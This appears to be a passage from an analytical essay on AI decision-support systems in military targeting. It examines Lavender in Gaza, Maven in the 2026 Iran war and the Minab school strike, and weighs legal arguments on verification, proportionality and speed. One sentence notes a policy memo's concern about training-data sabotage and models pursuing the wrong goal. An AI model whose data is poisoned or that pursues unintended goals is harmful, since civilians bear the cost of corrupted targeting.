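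Schmitt thinks the tools can help a military comply with the law by finding intelligence that an analyst would miss. He suggests that failing to use them might, in some circumstances, breach the duty to take precautions. But he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses the tools, and he calls reports that analysts accept their output without further assessment "especially troubling".

One of his own distinctions supports Bo and Dorsey's argument. He writes that an officer can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but that verifying a suspected fighter who is not currently fighting takes far more effort. The men on Lavender's list were reportedly at home, usually at night with their families. Elliott adds that Israel had no troops inside Gaza when the war began, so rocket fire was the main threat that called for urgent strikes.

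Renato Wolf (2025) offers a more exact test in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. He reads "feasible" to mean that a military must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, which may include delay, extra staff and the escape of actual militants.

A rough calculation shows how the test could work. The ten-minute review of 37,000 names described earlier would take about 6,167 staff-hours. If it caught half of 3,700 errors, it would take 1,850 wrongly listed people off the list, using about three hours and twenty minutes of staff time for each. On those assumptions, it is hard to argue that the review would take too many staff.

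Delay is a better argument, since militants who are still alive can fight. One of the magazine's sources defended the system by saying that in war there is no time to "incriminate every target". But he also said that junior militants did not justify the manpower, and another officer said that the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on them. If one of these men mattered so little, waiting to verify him would have done little harm. The army could reply that thousands of junior fighters matter as a group, even if each one matters little.

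### Precautions before the reviewer sees a name

Wolf cites Bo and Dorsey among those who have focused on the human operator's time, knowledge and biases. He argues that the duty to verify also applies to earlier choices. A military decides which groups are lawful targets, whether to use software to sort people into them, which characteristics the software looks for and how high a rating is enough. It then has to find the right person.

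The characteristics matter because most of them are only indirect signs that a man belongs to Hamas's armed wing, which would make him a lawful target. In a book, Unit 8200's commander recommends that such a system consider whether someone shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changes his phone every few months. These signs do not themselves make a man a lawful target, and they are useful only if, together with other signs, they separate militants from civilians well enough.

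Wolf illustrates the trade-off in setting the threshold with an example in which a military lists only people who show every chosen characteristic. Of those listed, 99% are real targets, but half of all real targets go unlisted. If the military also lists people who show most of the characteristics, it finds more militants but lists more civilians.

As in Greipl's example of the unusual walk, more time for review may not correct a mistake that starts in the training data, such as labelling civil defence workers as militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

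Wolf's first suggested precaution is to measure how often the software marks civilians as targets. According to +972 Magazine, the army did something close to this when it checked its random sample, but then treated the result as a reason to drop other checks. Under Wolf's test, a known error rate of 10% is a reason to look for further precautions, because halving a high error rate protects more people than halving a low one.

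Wolf's criticism of Bo and Dorsey is partly fair. They do ask how militaries develop target profiles, and they warn about poor training data, but they base their legal conclusion mainly on the lack of time. His approach would give them a second argument, since a military could breach the duty to verify by choosing bad characteristics even if its reviewers were not rushed.

### Human rules and the software's share of the harm

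Omand told The National that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. Much of the reporting supports him. According to the officers, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's armed wing regardless of rank, to bomb them at home, to use unguided bombs on junior men and to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each. They also described strikes on senior commanders, whom the army hardly needed Lavender to identify, in which it accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

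To see how much the limits on civilian deaths matter, suppose that an army bombs the homes of 100 listed men, ten of whom are civilians, and that each strike also kills five civilian relatives or neighbours. The strikes kill 510 civilians. Sixty of them die because the software listed the wrong men: the ten men themselves and the 50 people killed with them. The other 450 would die even if the list were perfect.

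One officer said that after the first week the limit dropped from 15 civilian deaths to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" because the army could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The army later raised the limit again.

But the software made a broad targeting policy practical. In earlier wars, the officers said, Israel listed a few dozen senior militants and staff investigated each one. When the army expanded the list to tens of thousands, it turned to automation because staff could not do the work by hand. If staff in the example above could have found only 20 of the militants without software, strikes under the same rules would have killed 100 civilians instead of 510. Most of the additional deaths would then come from the number of strikes the software made possible, which supports Dorsey's concern about scale more than her concern about machine error.

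The officers' accounts also suggest why more targets led to more strikes. One recalled superiors shouting for targets, which is an incentive rather than a bias. Another said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. His decision is closer to the action bias that Bo and Dorsey describe, although he may also have felt pressure from superiors.

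The evidence for automation bias is less clear. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue. But the magazine's sources said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's choices as orders, which an officer could do without trusting the software. One officer said that he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", so trust may also have played a part.

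The public casualty figures are not detailed enough to separate these causes. +972 Magazine cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families, many of which died together at home. The figures do not show which strikes began with a name from Lavender.

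## The Iran war, standards of acceptable harm, and proposed remedies

A rushed officer may approve the wrong target. Dorsey also argues that if a military works at high speed for months, its officers may come to see that speed, and the civilian deaths that go with it, as normal. Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done, so a change in normal practice could lower the standard. Dorsey's main example is the casualty cut-off value, the expected civilian death toll above which a strike needs higher approval. In 2026 she and Woodcock applied the argument about speed to the US war on Iran.

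### How a number can become a standard

Dorsey writes that the United States introduced casualty cut-off values in 2011, although she also mentions a reported threshold of 30 in the earlier Iraq war. Some were set at zero, so any expected civilian death required a senior officer's approval. She accepts the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn's account that the values were meant to make officers refer hard decisions to their superiors, not to mark what the law allows. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine as ineffective.

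Dorsey worries about anchoring, in which the first figure people see influences their later judgments. Suppose the cut-off is 15 expected civilian deaths and staff expect a strike to kill 12. The cut-off determines only who may approve the strike. The commander must still consider whether using a smaller bomb or striking later would save some of the 12, and whether the remaining deaths would be excessive for this target. But because 12 looks low next to 15, the commander may feel that the strike is already acceptable. A casualty estimate from software could have the same effect, as could a high place on a target list, which may make a person seem more important than he is.

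This is plausible, but Dorsey infers it from general psychology and how thresholds work, without measurements of commanders' decisions. A low threshold can also make expected deaths seem less acceptable, so the level of the threshold may matter more than having one. Twelve deaths look like a lot next to a cut-off of zero, and one Israeli officer complained that a limit of five made it hard to attack at all.

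Dorsey also argues that no number could settle proportionality, because civilian harm includes injury, displacement and lost livelihoods as well as deaths, and the military advantage of a strike depends on the circumstances. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, agree that a formula cannot weigh values that have no common measure. A book chapter, *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026), argues more optimistically that AI is likely to make some vague elements of targeting law more objective. These views are partly compatible. Software might count the people in a building better than an analyst can, but a commander would still have to judge how many deaths a target justifies.

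Commanders must also consider precautions before they judge proportionality. If waiting until night would cut the expected deaths from 12 to two without any military disadvantage, the commander must wait, and proportionality then applies to the two. If she starts by deciding that 12 deaths are acceptable, ten people die who would have lived had she waited. Dorsey and Luke Moffett, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, write in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that states are skipping straight to proportionality because precautions take time.

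Dorsey concedes that militaries relied on numbers long before AI. In Vietnam, US officials used the Hamlet Evaluation System to score villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control, but the inputs were subjective and some staff manipulated the data. After 2001, US forces estimated civilian harm with a program nicknamed "Bugsplat". She says AI adds speed and repetition. Each round of strikes influences the estimates for the next, so the accepted level of harm can gradually rise.

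Woodcock and Dorsey extend this reasoning from numbers to pace. Words such as "feasible" and "excessive" leave commanders some discretion. If most commanders approve targets within seconds, an investigator may come to treat a few seconds as reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey describe this as a risk, and to show that it had happened they would need evidence that a court, a military manual or an official inquiry had accepted less checking because fast operations had become normal.

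The standard could also become stricter. Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes an extra precaution feasible, a military with that technology may have to take the precaution. For example, a force that can check a site against fresh imagery in two minutes has a weaker excuse for skipping the check than one that needs a day.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Woodcock and Dorsey, it killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, from May 2026, puts the death toll at over 170.

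Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the military's target database was out of date, that people inside the system knew it, and that AI helped turn old records into strikes faster than anyone could check them. They don't claim that AI mistook the school for a military site. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency said in a Sky documentary that staff had warned their superiors about the database. The agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but he said many records went unreviewed for longer. He also said analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran.

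Branka Marijan, a senior fellow at the Canadian think tank CIGI, writes that later reporting points to outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, as the likely cause. Global Security Review takes a similar view and adds that people validated the strike with satellite imagery.

The Arms Control Association cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Woodcock and Dorsey wrote on 17 July 2026 that the Pentagon had still issued no official statement. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two main failures: staff missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and the military's systems did not share data with each other. These findings come from press accounts rather than a published report.

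None of these accounts shows that software proposed the school as a target. US forces used Maven widely that day, and Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that AI played some part in the operation. Military officials refused to tell Futurism whether Claude, the Anthropic model that ran inside Maven, had played a role in this strike. The clearest admission concerns a 2024 US strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Marijan reports that The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars investigated that strike. Al-Rawi is the first person publicly known to have died in a strike for which officials admitted using AI to help with targeting.

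Both sides therefore agree that the error began with old intelligence. They differ over whether speed kept anyone from catching it. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a plausible way this could have happened but have little direct evidence that it did. If planners put the site on a target list weeks before the war, they had time to check it, and the pace on 28 February matters less. If someone did look at satellite imagery, they checked the site and still missed the error. Staff can also make such mistakes without this software. CSET lists NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 among the errors that led militaries to look for better tools. Better-connected software might have shown the analyst's note to the person approving the strike.

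The military could largely settle the question by releasing its records. They would show when the site entered the target list, whether Maven handled it, how long the reviewer spent on it and how old the last image was.

Woodcock and Dorsey's legal argument is stronger than their causal one because it doesn't depend on AI. The duty to verify targets applies to whoever plans an attack, whatever tools they use. Woodcock and Dorsey say that if senior staff knew the records were out of date and used them anyway, the strike was arguably reckless rather than a genuine accident.

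### Targets generated and targets struck

Writers on the Iran war often confuse the number of targets that software generated with the number that forces struck. Forces may never attack a target that software generated, and they may strike one that analysts found years earlier without AI. Neither number measures how long anyone spent checking the targets.

The best-sourced figure for targets struck is more than 13,000, from US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 6 April, the 38th day of the war. That is an average of about 342 a day. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the total two days later. According to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), he said that 4,000 of them were dynamic targets, which forces engage in real time. Commanders presumably had more choice about how quickly to strike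 most of the other 9,000.

The figure of 1,000 also began as a count of strikes. The Conversation quotes a Washington Post report of 4 March that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping them do so and calls the pace a tenfold increase. Other writers turned the figure into a count of what the software produced:

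- The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
- Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits AI with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day.
- Dorsey and Moffett, in their post for the Lieber Institute, write that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 an hour.
- Woodcock and Dorsey, two months later, describe 1,000 an hour as a Pentagon ambition.

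At 1,000 targets a day, the software would have generated 38,000 in 38 days, almost three times the number struck. At 1,000 an hour, it would have passed 13,000 before the end of the first day. Dorsey's posts are inconsistent about the hourly figure, and the safest reading is that US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day with Maven's help.

The figure with the weakest support is 5,000 targets in 96 hours. Woodcock and Dorsey attribute it to "reports" and add that Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's xAI, generated 2,000 of them. The 2,000 figure resembles one in a sworn court statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. As quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, Stanley said that Maven had helped the military fire more than 2,000 munitions at "2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". He was counting targets struck, and in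 the quoted passage he doesn't say that Grok found them.

The medical publisher BMJ's *AI warfare demands a new era of humanitarian law* also gives roughly 2,000 targets struck in the first four days. That figure fits the other totals better than 5,000 does. If forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, a total of 2,000 means they averaged about 333 on each of the next three days, close to the average for the whole campaign. A total of 5,000 would mean about 1,333 on each of those days, more than on the opening day that officials publicized.

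Shoker and Dorsey contrast claims of precision with Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. The count covers the whole war, so it doesn't show how many people died in AI-supported strikes. They also compare the tempo to that of the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq, which reportedly killed an average of 300 civilians a day. By their figures, the average in Iran was about 43. Iraq also saw a ground invasion, and the Iranian count may be incomplete, so the comparison doesn't show that AI saved lives. But it also doesn't support the claim that a faster campaign kills more civilians per day.

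### Slowing down and proving it works

The Iran figures give a rough idea of how much staff time Dorsey's checkpoints and longer timelines would require. Ten extra minutes on each of the 9,000 non-dynamic targets would take 1,500 staff-hours, or about four people working ten-hour days for all 38 days. Even if each check needed several specialists, a force of that size could probably find them. But the extra minutes would not have helped at Minab unless the reviewer could see the analyst's note.

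Dorsey also wants militaries to compare the harm they predicted with the harm that occurred, using the same measures before and after a strike. If staff expected no deaths in 100 strikes and investigators later found 40, they would know their estimates were too low. This could counteract the upward creep in accepted harm, because commanders would anchor on a figure corrected for actual deaths. The comparison is difficult in an air campaign, where nobody from the attacking force can visit the site, so Dorsey suggests working with non-governmental organisations and using reports from affected communities.

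Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should examine the whole human-machine system, including the data, interface, operators, chain of command and pace of work. AI companies mostly test models on fixed tasks, and a good score on those tasks is weak evidence of how an officer will handle thousands of outputs under pressure. Testing the whole system could provide evidence about deference to AI that laboratory experiments have not provided.

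They would also place the burden of proof on states before deployment. Assaad and Dorsey want governments to demand similar proof from suppliers before they buy. Neither pair specifies the standard a system must meet. No system could meet a standard of zero errors, but some might do at least as well as the same staff working without the software. An error-rate standard would also rely on numbers, though counting misidentified buildings is a more reasonable use of them than deciding how many deaths a target is worth.

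The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence helped develop a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. According to a Pentagon report to Congress that Shoker and Dorsey discuss, these tools cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise.

Shoker and Dorsey answer that saving time is not the same as protecting civilians better. They are right that the figure leaves out the most important result, which is how many schools and clinics staff missed with and without the tools. They also worry that the military will use the saved time to strike faster. Still, Minab seems to have lacked a quick and accurate check of civilian data. If the tools work, they also support Shoker and Dorsey's legal argument, because a military could hardly call a two-minute check infeasible.

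The same report to Congress shows that the center's staff fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025, leaving fewer specialists to judge whether the software protects people.

### Reception in 2026

The clearest sign of Dorsey's influence is Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing for talks at the United Nations. It cites her post with Bo, their journal article and her article on proportionality to support its points about speed, precautions and human judgment. Like Dorsey, Human Rights Watch warns that the standard of civilian protection may gradually fall. Its main demand is an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards, a tougher measure than any of the remedies Dorsey lists.

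Rosen and Anderson-Samways make similar arguments, without citing Dorsey, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They write that the software narrows the choices before a human sees them, and they also cover automation bias, cognitive offloading and deskilling. They give more attention than Dorsey to sabotage, such as an adversary corrupting the training data, and to models that pursue the wrong goal. They want the Pentagon to extend its policy on autonomous weapons to decision support, name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI targeting, and have operators review every AI-generated target at each stage. At 1,000 targets a day, reviewing every target at each stage would either slow the campaign or require many more reviewers.

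Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher at the University of Aberdeen, puts less emphasis on time. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, she argues that when software turns raw data into a finished target profile, the operator loses the context needed to judge whether the target is lawful. If she is right, longer deadlines will not help much unless reviewers can also examine the underlying intelligence.

CSET focuses more on what the software can do for a military. Its July 2026 study proposes using AI to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions and to keep artillery supplied with ammunition. CSET acknowledges many of the same risks, including pressure on commanders to cut both personnel and time, but concludes that the net effect on civilians will depend largely on how well leaders implement and oversee the systems. It also cites research on how AI could reduce civilian harm.

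Sari and Evans offer the most direct legal alternative, although they don't cite Dorsey either. They argue that a commander may lawfully rely on an AI output if she has good reason to believe that the system meets the law's requirements and if she considers any other information reasonably available. She can rely on the work of developers and reviewers rather than test the system herself. If she lacks that assurance, her staff must recheck the outputs by hand, which slows the process to human speed and removes much of the reason for using AI. They write that launching an attack with neither safeguard is "no better than flipping a coin".

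This position allows more speed than Dorsey's, because people can make many of the judgments before the war, while designing and testing the system. Sari and Evans think that a machine could detect the presence of civilians fairly easily, but that it would struggle to decide who is a lawful target and, above all, whether expected harm is excessive. The kind of testing that Shoker and Dorsey propose could provide the assurance that Sari and Evans require. The two pairs would still disagree about using a well-tested system at high tempo, since Dorsey doubts that a commander who follows such a system hundreds of times will keep considering the other information.

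Sari and Evans's main recommendation is that the British Ministry of Defence decide what the law requires of military AI and tell companies before they spend heavily on systems that British forces could not lawfully use.
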